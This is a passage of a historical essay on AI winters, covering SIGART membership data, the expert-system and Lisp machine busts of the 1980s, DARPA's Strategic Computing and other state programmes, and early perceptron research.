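Haigh accepts that DARPA's terms became stricter but denies that this amounted to an AI winter, because the field as a whole kept growing. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, and 3,500 by mid-1978.

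That is growth of about 23 per cent a year, slightly faster than the rate of about 19 per cent a year between 1969 and 1973, before the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half over the nine years from 1969, so a general rise in the number of computer scientists explains only a small part of the increase. By the end of those nine years, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

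Haigh's second source is Google's database of words in printed books, in which "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common during the 1970s. Use of the phrase had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which historians usually call a golden age for AI. Other signs of growth were the nearly 1,000 people who registered for the main international AI conference in 1977 and the national association that American researchers founded in 1979. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the history of the field's name, Haigh adds that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977.

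However, joining a society costs little, and membership numbers do not measure grant funding. Some members worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them, and a DARPA cut to MIT's budget would not have affected them. Funding was also far more concentrated than people were. DARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. Cuts at two or three laboratories could therefore remove a large share of the field's funding while barely changing the number of people in it.

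Haigh concedes in Communications of the ACM that any slowdown at DARPA hit the most visible laboratories hardest, and that their researchers and graduates were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. This would explain why people in the field remember a winter that does not appear in its membership figures. It does not make the memories false, since the people who recorded them had worked in the places that DARPA had funded most generously.

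Conference attendance and printed mentions of AI fell in the second winter, which is a better reason to take Haigh's measures seriously. If signs of interest fall in a real winter, their rise in the 1970s is evidence that nothing comparable was happening then. Interest might lag behind funding by a year or two, as students finish courses they have already started, but a lag can hardly explain five years of faster growth.

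Haigh has shown fairly convincingly that interest in AI did not fall in the United States, whereas it would have fallen in a full AI winter. The other side of the debate has shown that machine translation, robotics at SRI and speech research lost funding, and that the leading laboratories lost much of their independence. Nobody has shown that total American spending on AI fell. Showing this would require adding up the grants from DARPA, the NSF and other agencies for each year and adjusting the totals for inflation.

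The American 1970s are a weak case of a general AI winter and should not count as a full one in a base rate. They are better evidence of what can happen to a single line of research while the field around it grows. Speech research went without large-scale DARPA support for eight years, and machine translation went without substantial government money for about twenty. Both gaps were longer than either AI winter by the usual dates.

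## The expert-systems industry and the Lisp machine companies

The second AI winter began with the decline of two businesses that shared many customers. Software firms sold tools for building expert systems, and hardware firms sold Lisp machines, costly workstations built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language of the 1970s and 1980s. The software firms failed because companies found expert systems too expensive to build and maintain, and the hardware firms failed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less money.

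### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base is a collection of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The inference engine is a general program that finds the rules that apply to a case and carries them out. Here are three rules for checking computer orders:

- **Controller rule:** if a disk drive has no controller, add one.
- **Cabinet rule:** if a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
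- **Slot rule:** if a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only the controller rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller needs a slot and none is free, so the cabinet rule applies and the engine adds a second cabinet. That creates a free slot, and the slot rule puts the controller in it. No more rules apply, so the engine stops and prints the completed order.

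No one programmed that sequence of rules, so in principle engineers can add a rule without rewriting the others. But the program can use only the information in its rules. If the manufacturer starts selling a drive with a built-in controller, the program will still add a separate controller, and then a cabinet to hold it. Someone has to notice the mistake, change the controller rule and check that the other rules still work.

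The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, they interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the experts when the answers were wrong. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group built DENDRAL, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The group also separated the engine of Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, from its medical rules, which showed that an engine could be reused. An engine sold without rules was called a shell, and shells became one of the industry's main products.

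### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The industry's best advertisement was XCON, a program that checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer. DEC's customers chose their own components, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that did not work together. Before XCON, technical editors checked every order by hand, which held up production. Polit, a DEC employee, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate the work had failed before DEC tried an expert system.

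John McDermott's 1980 paper *R1*, titled after the program's original name, describes how he built the program. He spent five or six days learning the basics, studied two manuals and wrote a first version with fewer than 200 rules about computer configuration. It could handle only the simplest orders. For the next four months DEC's experts pointed out its mistakes, and McDermott corrected or split the rules responsible. By June 1980 the program had 772 rules. Histories often give the number as 480, which leaves out the general rules needed to apply the ones about configuration.

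A typical order had about 90 components and took XCON about 800 steps to process. On average, any of three rules could follow the previous one, so a program that tried every path would face 3⁸⁰⁰ of them, a number with 382 digits. Lighthill had described this combinatorial explosion. XCON avoided it because its rules almost always contained enough knowledge to choose an acceptable next step. It needed trial and error only to arrange certain modules in sequence.

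Six experts tested the program on 50 orders in late 1979, spending an hour or two on each result. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. McDermott's team corrected the rules, and the program then configured all 50 orders correctly. Because the rerun used the same orders, it could not show how often the corrected program would fail on new ones.

DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980 and soon found that the program needed ongoing maintenance. Most of the engineers who took over this work had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it alone. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and a few years later it had 2,500. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

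This growth shows that a system that began with a few hundred rules could need thousands more to remain useful. It does not cleanly refute Feigenbaum's claim about a few hundred rules, because some of the growth came from XCON's success, as DEC extended it from one model of computer to many. Soloway et al. describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but say it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was developing a new rule language to make changes easier.

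Estimates of what XCON saved differ by a factor of six. Haigh writes that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Other accounts give $40 million over six years, which is less than $7 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year for XCON alone. At that rate the savings would pass $40 million in under two years, so DEC's annual figure is more plausible than the six-year total. It still deserves some caution, because DEC sold computers to AI developers.

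The difference matters because XCON was expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, according to *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC's own specialists that Haigh cites. If each cost $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only an assumption, the total was $5.9 million. That is a small share of a $40 million annual saving, but most of a $7 million one.

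### Why the software market failed

XCON led many other companies to try expert systems. Investment in the technology was around $1 billion in 1985, according to Senator. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system services company in 1983, later recalled that a new firm seemed to appear every week.

DEC's XCON was a poor guide to what other customers could expect from expert systems. According to Time, for several years companies had no other expert system in commercial use by which to judge the technology. DEC was an unusually capable customer because it made computers and had worked with AI laboratories for years, and its problem involved a fixed list of parts and answers that experts could check.

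An imaginary insurance company that buys a shell to assess applications shows how the trouble developed for a more ordinary customer:

1. **Gathering rules.** The shell is empty. The insurer has to pay knowledge engineers to interview its underwriters, who may find it hard to explain their own decisions. Senator identifies this work as the main cost of an expert system, so buying the shell is only the beginning.
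2. **Connecting the system.** The applications are in a database on the insurer's existing computers. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis based partly on more than 20 interviews with people from the industry, lists incompatibility with customers' internal systems among the causes of failure.
3. **Unusual cases.** The system does well on the test cases. Then somebody applies to insure a houseboat, and the program treats it as a house. Engineers called this brittleness.
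4. **Maintenance.** The law changes, the insurer introduces new policies, and the program cannot learn about either. Staff have to find and rewrite the rules affected.
5. **Hiring.** The insurer bought the system to reduce its dependence on scarce experts, and now needs AI specialists to maintain it. These were scarce too, and their wages had risen. DEC trained its own, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.
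6. **Small gains.** Assessing applications may be only part of an underwriter's job. Senator makes this point about doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis, so a program that diagnoses well does not save them much work.

Customers could tolerate some of these problems if the savings were large enough, as they probably were at DEC. Many customers did not save enough, and the companies that sold the tools lost business. Teknowledge, a leading expert-system firm that Feigenbaum had co-founded, lost $6.7 million in one quarter on sales of $3.8 million, which were down 31 per cent, according to the trade news service Tech Monitor. The company cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation, blaming falling revenue from its tools, heavy spending on development and marketing, and price competition.

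Some of the damage was avoidable. Phillips also blames inexperienced managers who came from universities, confusion about whether the firms were selling products or consulting, and the firms' failure to temper what customers and the press expected. But better managers would still have had to sell a product whose main cost came after the sale and fell on the customer.

More ambitious research tried to remove the brittleness of expert systems by supplying the common sense they lacked. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the mid-1980s, set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 years of human effort, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules, far more than XCON had, but the general learner never materialised. Adding rules had not overcome the limits of hand-written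 knowledge.

### Why relational databases lasted

Haigh's example of a boom that lasted is relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. The crucial early work on them came from IBM and the University of California, Berkeley. Pioneers of both databases and expert systems won Turing Awards, but Oracle and other database companies thrived while the market for expert-system software collapsed.

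Haigh attributes the collapse mainly to most companies' struggle to develop the in-house expertise that expert systems required. This cannot be the whole explanation, since large databases need specialists too. Companies probably also got more use from database specialists, who could apply the same skills to all the sales and payroll records a company already had. An expert system covered one narrow task, and its owner had to start gathering knowledge again for the next.

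Much of the technology survived in other products. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their software. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in the 1990s the same basic idea returned as "business logic" and automated rules became central to network security. So expert systems still worked for some well-defined tasks when the market collapsed, but for far fewer than investors had paid for, and extending them to others was slow and expensive. In deep-learning terms, this was an investment bust combined with something close to a scaling plateau.

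### Why cheaper workstations replaced Lisp machines

Lisp machines solved real problems with the PDP-10, the DEC computer that many AI laboratories used in the 1970s. Lisp stores almost everything, including programs, as lists, and each link in a list contains two memory addresses. On the PDP-10, each address had only 18 bits, enough for 262,144 locations, and large AI programs needed more. Several people also shared each PDP-10, which made it slow for interactive work, and its instructions did not suit Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc* (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues), a student history of the largest Lisp machine company, cites a comparison by Tom Knight, who designed an early Lisp machine at MIT. A short program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine.

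The advantage did not last, because makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had far more customers. Manufacturers had built only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. Suppose a new processor costs $20 million to design. A company has to recover $10,000 per machine if it sells 2,000 machines, but only $100 if it sells 200,000. The larger company can charge less and still afford to design its next processor sooner.

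Expert systems did not strictly need special hardware. The original version of XCON ran on a PDP-10. When Carnegie Group and other AI software firms began rewriting their tools in C, customers could run them on ordinary workstations, which Tech Monitor called a body blow to companies such as Symbolics. In *The Lisp Machine* (1991), Withington, a Symbolics employee, also attributed these companies' difficulties to the move towards standard equipment and to advances in RISC processors, which use simpler instructions. Withington denied that the Lisp machine was dead, but accepted that many of the companies selling it were.

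The collapse in Lisp machine sales was a failure of one kind of computer. A customer who replaced a Lisp machine with a Sun workstation might have continued the same AI project at lower cost, so the fall in sales overstates the decline in AI spending.

### Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc.

The rival companies Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics both came out of MIT's AI laboratory. Richard Greenblatt founded LMI in 1979 and wanted to finance it from customers' orders, without outside investors. Dan Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, calls this plan totally unrealistic for a company that had to manufacture hardware. Weinreb was not neutral, because he was a founder of Symbolics. Symbolics started in 1980 with 21 founders, most of them from the same laboratory, and raised venture capital.

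LMI remained small. It introduced its Lambda machine in 1983 and sold about 200 of them. Texas Instruments bought a stake in the company and licensed its design. LMI went bankrupt in 1987, before its next machine reached the market. A successor company, GigaMos Systems, bought what was left but lost its assets after a Canadian political scandal involving its backer in 1989.

Symbolics launched its first machine in 1981 and grew rapidly until 1986. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue for the next few years, in millions of dollars:

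| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product revenue fell by 45 per cent in two years, but total revenue fell by only 29 per cent because income from training and consulting doubled. Existing customers were evidently still using their machines while fewer people bought new ones.

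Symbolics lost $18.1 million in the first quarter of fiscal 1987. Around January 1987 it laid off 160 people, 17 per cent of its staff. The board had just hired Brian Sear as chief operating officer. Sear cut costs and wanted to sell the software separately from the hardware, but the co-founder and chief executive, Russell Noftsker, wanted to focus on expensive, specialised machines. In January 1988 the board forced both out. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy a few years later, and a private successor continued to maintain the old machines.

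Graylin and colleagues mainly blame Symbolics itself for its decline. The company designed its own chips, operating system and applications, ran its own factories, and had no agreed idea of what business it was in. These were serious weaknesses, but Symbolics had grown despite them before 1986, and LMI also failed with a very different approach to finance. Cheaper competition better explains why the decline began when it did.

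A fall in military demand may also have contributed. DARPA had funded many expert-system projects that used Symbolics machines, and Graylin and colleagues link part of the drop in sales to the end of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. The programme continued until 1993, so slower spending is a more likely cause than its end. DARPA was also scaling back its Strategic Computing Initiative in the same years.

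### How deep and how long the winter was

Estimates of the winter's depth vary with the measure:

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics, total revenue | $114.2 million (1986) | $81.1 million (1988) | 29% |
| Symbolics, product revenue | $101.6 million (1986) | $55.6 million (1988) | 45% |
| Papers on AI applications in use | 30 (1989) | 16 (1993) | 47% |
| Attendance at the main American AI conference | 5,334 (1986) | 1,379 (1993) | 74% |
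| Mentions of AI in books | Late-1980s peak | 2010 | More than two-thirds |

The papers come from a conference on applications of AI that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) started in 1989, and Senator counted them for each year up to 1996. The conference accepted only systems that people were already using, so the count is a rough guide to AI in business. The count also depends on how strict the organisers were. Council minutes in AI Magazine record about 100 submissions for the new conference, and 30 papers appeared. A fall to 16 could reflect fewer working systems, less interest in writing about them or tougher selection.

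The attendance figures for AAAI's main meeting come from a single data analysis, so they are less reliable than an official series from the association would be. They probably overstate the decline in research, because the meeting resembled a trade show by the mid-1980s and many of the people who stopped attending may have been selling products or recruiting. The 1986 and 1993 figures are also hard to compare because the main international AI conference met in odd-numbered years, so AAAI competed with it in 1993 but not in 1986.

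Haigh's combined count for several AI conferences avoids this problem. It reached its low point around 1999, which is better evidence that interest was still falling after 1993, the usual date for the end of the winter. That date marks, at best, the end of the decline in one measure, the number of papers on applications, and there were still only 18 of those in 1996.

Mentions in books suggest that expert systems declined more than AI as a whole. Haigh reports that at its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence", but it then declined faster. Some of this decline happened because companies renamed their rule-based programs. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any more.

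The software industry's bust looks surprisingly mild when measured by company closures. Senator names four leading firms, none of which still exists, but all four outlasted the winter as it is usually dated. Carnegie Group was bought in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999. Teknowledge continued until some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp, which had moved its main product to personal computers, sold its assets in 2019. The firms survived by shrinking or changing what they sold, so counting bankruptcies alone would miss much of the bust.

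None of these measures gives total spending on AI, the figure a forecaster would most want. The revenue figures come closest, but they cover only one hardware company, which had problems of its own. They suggest that the bust took years to unfold, since Symbolics still had more than half of its peak product revenue in fiscal 1988. The recovery took much longer. Investors returned to AI in large numbers only after 2012, this time to fund neural networks.

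## The state programmes of the 1980s in the United States, Japan and Britain

Governments paid for much of the AI boom of the 1980s, mainly because they were afraid of falling behind Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. The United States responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, Britain with the Alvey programme and the European Community with the ESPRIT research programme. Public funding for AI research fell at different times in some of these countries and did not fall in others.

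### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The first four generations of computers used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth would use many processors at once and run programs written in logic. In logic programming, people write facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by finding a proof. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Kenji's parent and Kenji is Mari's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can prove that Aiko is Mari's grandparent.

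Each step in such a proof is one logical inference. A typical workstation could make about 100,000 inferences a second, and the project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion. MITI and Japanese computer companies set up an institute in Tokyo to do the work.

Japan's Fifth Generation project spent a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, from 1982 to 1994. The $850 million often given in popular accounts was a planned budget. The project caused alarm out of proportion to its spending. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum campaigned for massive public investment in expert systems, warning that Japan would otherwise overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. The United States went on to spend about three times as much as Japan's project on Strategic Computing alone.

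The Japanese institute produced five parallel computers, a programming language called KL1 and a range of software, including a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. It did not produce the machines many people had expected, which would hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The computers also failed commercially because ordinary workstations soon outperformed them, as happened with Lisp machines.

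Logic programming was also hard to combine with parallel computing. A logic program normally tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. This is difficult to coordinate across many processors, so a KL1 program chose one suitable rule and discarded the alternatives. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but they lost some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI.

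### Strategic Computing's plan

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the American programme. DARPA commissioned the history and later stopped paying for it, so Roland and Shiman had better access than most outsiders without having to write an official version. They put the programme's cost at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, on top of DARPA's existing spending on computer research.

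Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and the result would be machine intelligence. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted military applications that would pull the research along. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's Clint Kelly helped to choose three that would interest the armed forces. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, matches each to a service:

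- **Army:** an autonomous land vehicle, which would drive itself across country.
- **Air Force:** a "pilot's associate", which would advise a pilot in flight.
- **Navy:** battle management software, which would help commanders monitor and assign their ships.

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the programme assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. This was a bet on scaling, though mostly with hand-written programs.

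The hardware improved as planned. By 1988 the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with about 65,000 simple processors, could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. Most of the AI software did not improve to match. A vision system that could follow one kind of road could not follow every other kind, and researchers never made their general-purpose expert-system tools usable for the military projects. Roland and Shiman conclude that AI "did not scale". Speech recognition did meet its targets, partly because it ran on faster computers.

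The programme was an imperfect test of the assumption. DARPA started the military applications at the same time as the research they depended on, so contractors had to meet their early deadlines with existing technology. Budget cuts then delayed the delivery of parallel computers to some contractors. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the book, suggests that many of the goals were premature, which fits vision and expert systems better than it fits speech.

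### The end of the autonomous land vehicle

Martin Marietta, a large defence contractor, built the autonomous land vehicle and tested it near Denver. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro describes the vehicle as a robot 12 feet tall with eight wheels. Shapiro was called in at the last minute to improve a 300-page proposal for the project and found that it contained no technical approach.

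The vehicle eventually worked, within limits. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had chosen itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. At its formal demonstration that November it reached the required top speed of 20 km/h and averaged 14 km/h, 4 km/h more than required. It also steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h.

The day after the demonstration, DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, a leading vision researcher, complained that it was "too much demo-driven". Martin Marietta's engineers were looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration and made little use of the new research. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the remaining targets and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for other researchers, few of whom wanted it. The agency cancelled the project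 in April 1988, days after Kelly had left.

The first phase of Strategic Computing's robot vehicle project had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed and related work would have cost another $5 million to $6 million a year. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in paying for one. One officer pointed out that a huge, slow, white machine would be an easy target. In 1984, Drew McDermott had described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed because its vehicles would not drive. The actual vehicle met its last targets, but it had no customer and was doing little for research.

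A cancellation like this was also fairly normal for DARPA. Roland and Shiman cite estimates that as many as 85 per cent of the agency's projects fail, so the end of one project is weak evidence that a whole field has stalled.

### How much DARPA cut

DARPA's spending on Strategic Computing was below its original plan in every year for which Roland and Shiman give a figure. Much of the programme went on chips and computers, so its total is a poor measure of AI funding. The last column of this table gives the computing office's spending on AI and robotics, including basic research outside the programme. All figures are in millions of dollars:

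| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing, planned | Strategic Computing, actual | AI and robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68.2 | – |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 | – |
| 1987 | 150 | 102.3 | 47 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | – |
| 1989 | 150 | – | under 31 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 | – |

AI and robotics lost just over a third of their funding in two years. Funding for expert systems fell slightly more steeply, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. The basic AI programme's budget fell by $13 million in a single year, to $21.8 million. That was almost exactly what DARPA had spent on basic AI research in 1984, according to the National Research Council, although inflation had since reduced its value.

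DARPA restored a large part of the basic AI budget for 1991, so the worst of the cut lasted two or three years. Interest in AI, measured by conference attendance or mentions in books, took far longer to recover.

### Budgets, leaders and results

General budget pressure explains why Strategic Computing grew more slowly than planned. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, reposted a March trade-press report that the programme's funding would almost double in fiscal 1985, from $50 million to $95 million. The actual figure was much lower, largely because DARPA transferred its work on gallium arsenide chips and some other projects to the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. In December 1985 the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. DARPA's computing offices lost 31 per cent of their combined budget for 1986.

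But these cuts had little effect on AI. Funding for AI research within Strategic Computing fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, or 8 per cent, and rose to $22.9 million the next year. By contrast, the budget for new computer designs fell by more than a third in 1986 and fell again in 1987. Money was less scarce when DARPA did cut AI heavily, with Strategic Computing receiving its largest allocation in fiscal 1988.

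A change of leadership better explains the timing. Kahn and Cooper had both left by the end of 1985. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, became the next head of the computing office. He doubted that general-purpose expert systems would work but kept raising the budget for expert systems. Amarel left in the autumn of 1987, and the mathematician Jacob Schwartz of New York University replaced him.

Schwartz thought DARPA was too small to force a technology forward and should wait for a promising one, as a surfer waits for a wave. He did not think AI was promising. He accepted that it was possible in principle, but compared the existing approach to trying to row to the moon. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon presented measurements of three years' progress in speech, navigation and language, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

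Schwartz's objections were mostly technical, so disappointment with results was a real cause of the cut. AI programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, and more computing power had not solved this. Schwartz was also selective, giving more money to speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle and starting to fund neural network research. Yet Amarel had known about many of the same weaknesses and had not made comparable cuts.

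The recovery also followed changes in personnel. Craig Fields, the senior official who had recruited Schwartz, at first pressed for deeper cuts, but Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects at DARPA, eventually persuaded Fields to restore much of the basic funding. Barry Boehm, who replaced Schwartz in November 1989, had been sceptical of AI before joining the agency but decided it could produce good technology. Leading researchers also told him their field depended on DARPA. There was no technical breakthrough between the cut and the recovery, which suggests that part of the cut depended on who was in charge.

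The end of the Cold War came too late to explain the cut in DARPA's AI budget. Victor Reis, who led the agency in 1990 and 1991, recalls in the interview *DARPA Director Victor Reis* (2007) that the big question of the time was what to do with DARPA. By then the AI budget had fallen and officials had decided to restore much of it.

### The turn to high-performance computing

As AI lost favour, DARPA put more effort into the parallel computers it had developed partly to run AI programs. Stephen Squires, who managed this work, found that these computers were also good at scientific calculation. He wanted machines that could perform a trillion operations a second, to simulate the weather or the flow of air around an aircraft. Roland and Shiman call the new plan "a body without a brain", meaning Strategic Computing without AI.

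Other agencies wanted such computers too. In September 1989 the White House science office published a plan for a national programme in high-performance computing, with $151 million of new money in the first year and nearly $600 million in the fifth. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, and the name disappeared from its budget in 1993. Government spending on advanced computing was therefore growing while AI's share of it shrank, so the AI winter was not visible in the total.

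### What Strategic Computing left behind

Speech recognition made the clearest progress. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words of continuous speech with 95 per cent accuracy, but it took about ten seconds to process each second of speech. Two years later its Sphinx system recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to the speed of speech. The vocabulary was no larger than DARPA's target for 1976, but that target covered only a limited number of speakers. DARPA also gave its contractors standard recordings for testing, which made their results comparable.

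Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles outlasted the one in Denver. The first Navlab was a van with computers and graduate students on board, and in early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. Its successor, built on a military utility vehicle, drove on highways at up to 62 miles per hour and used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had originally discounted. The Navlab team had built five vehicles by 1995.

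The military applications had mixed results. One of the Navy's expert systems took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely. The pilot's associate never entered service. It had done well in a demonstration in March 1988, but DARPA then ordered the developers to abandon experiments and produce something ready for an existing aircraft. They chose safer technology, and an Air Force scientist on the project considered the result a failure.

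The best-known product is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped military planners decide how to load and route ships and aircraft. Planners had done most of this by hand, which took days or weeks, and DART cut that to hours. In 1990 the military used it to plan the move of VII Corps, a large Army formation, from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

Popular accounts say that DART repaid 30 years of DARPA's spending on AI, either through savings in the Gulf War alone or by 1995, but neither version includes a calculation. DARPA's computing office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987. Thirty years at that rate would come to $1.4 billion, but spending was much lower in the 1960s and 1970s, so the total was probably several hundred million dollars. DART was evidently useful, and better planning for a whole war might conceivably save that much, but the claim is unproven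 without an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost if DART had not been used.

### Alvey and the differences between countries

Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project. A British delegation visited Tokyo in October 1981 and concluded that Britain should start its own programme instead. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom drew up the plan, and the £350 million programme ran from 1984 to 1990. It covered chip design, software engineering and human-computer interaction, as well as the "intelligent knowledge-based systems" that had brought British AI back into favour.

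Alvey did not get a second phase. The usual explanation is that some of its conditions were restricted to Britain, which caused friction with foreign partners, especially American ones. ESPRIT probably also weakened the case for a national programme by funding similar research. Neither reason has much to do with whether the AI research had succeeded. AI was only one of Alvey's subjects, so the £350 million is a poor measure of how much British AI lost when the programme ended.

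In Japan, spending on the Fifth Generation project peaked in 1991, two years after DARPA's AI budget fell by a third. MITI paid for further work until 1994, then backed research on neural networks, reportedly with similar funding. In South Korea, AI funding and publications were still rising, and Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, cites a 2018 article with a title describing the period as a "spring" for Korean AI.

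## Research that continued after funding fell

Much of today's AI grew out of research that the main funders of AI neglected in the 1970s and early 1980s. Neural networks, statistical models of language and probabilistic reasoning survived because others funded them, often under names other than AI. These fields sometimes lost funding outside the AI winters. Neural networks lost most of their American support in the 1960s, while symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by hand-written rules, was still growing. Symbolic AI dominated the field until the late 1980s.

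### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the first machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Each output unit multiplied the signals reaching it by their weights, added the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. When the answer was wrong, the machine adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights could do a task, this procedure would find one that did in a finite number of steps.

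The Navy announced the project in July 1958 with a simulation on an IBM computer. The program classified squares as being on the left or right of a field and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains that the demonstration was far more limited than the coverage suggested. The perceptron judged two images similar if they covered nearly the same pixels, so it could tell left from right but could not recognise a square that had moved across the field. Rosenblatt openly admitted this and in 1962 published a list of fifteen unsolved problems.

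### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest task that defeats a network with a single layer of weights is the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and the output unit switches on when the total is greater than a threshold *t*. The weights then have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
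| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work, and more training cannot help.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. Each input connects to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. When both inputs are 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off. The output is also correct in the other three cases.

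Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with exclusive-or in a 1961 review, and thought extra layers were the most attractive remedy. But nobody had a reliable general method for training the added layers. If the final answer was wrong, it was unclear which earlier weights to change.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's design included fixed units that each looked at some of the pixels and passed signals to the adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved that to compute parity, meaning whether an odd number of pixels is on, at least one fixed unit would have to look at every pixel. This defeats the purpose of combining many small observations. Exclusive-or is the two-pixel case of parity. They found a similar difficulty in deciding whether a figure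 is all in one piece.

Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Olazaran writes that they offered only a pessimistic, intuitive judgement about whether such networks could learn.

### How far the book caused the decline

Two of the three main American groups had given up neural networks before the book came out. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several layers. By about 1965 Widrow was moving to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove interference from a signal. The group's learning rule worked very well in these filters, and engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

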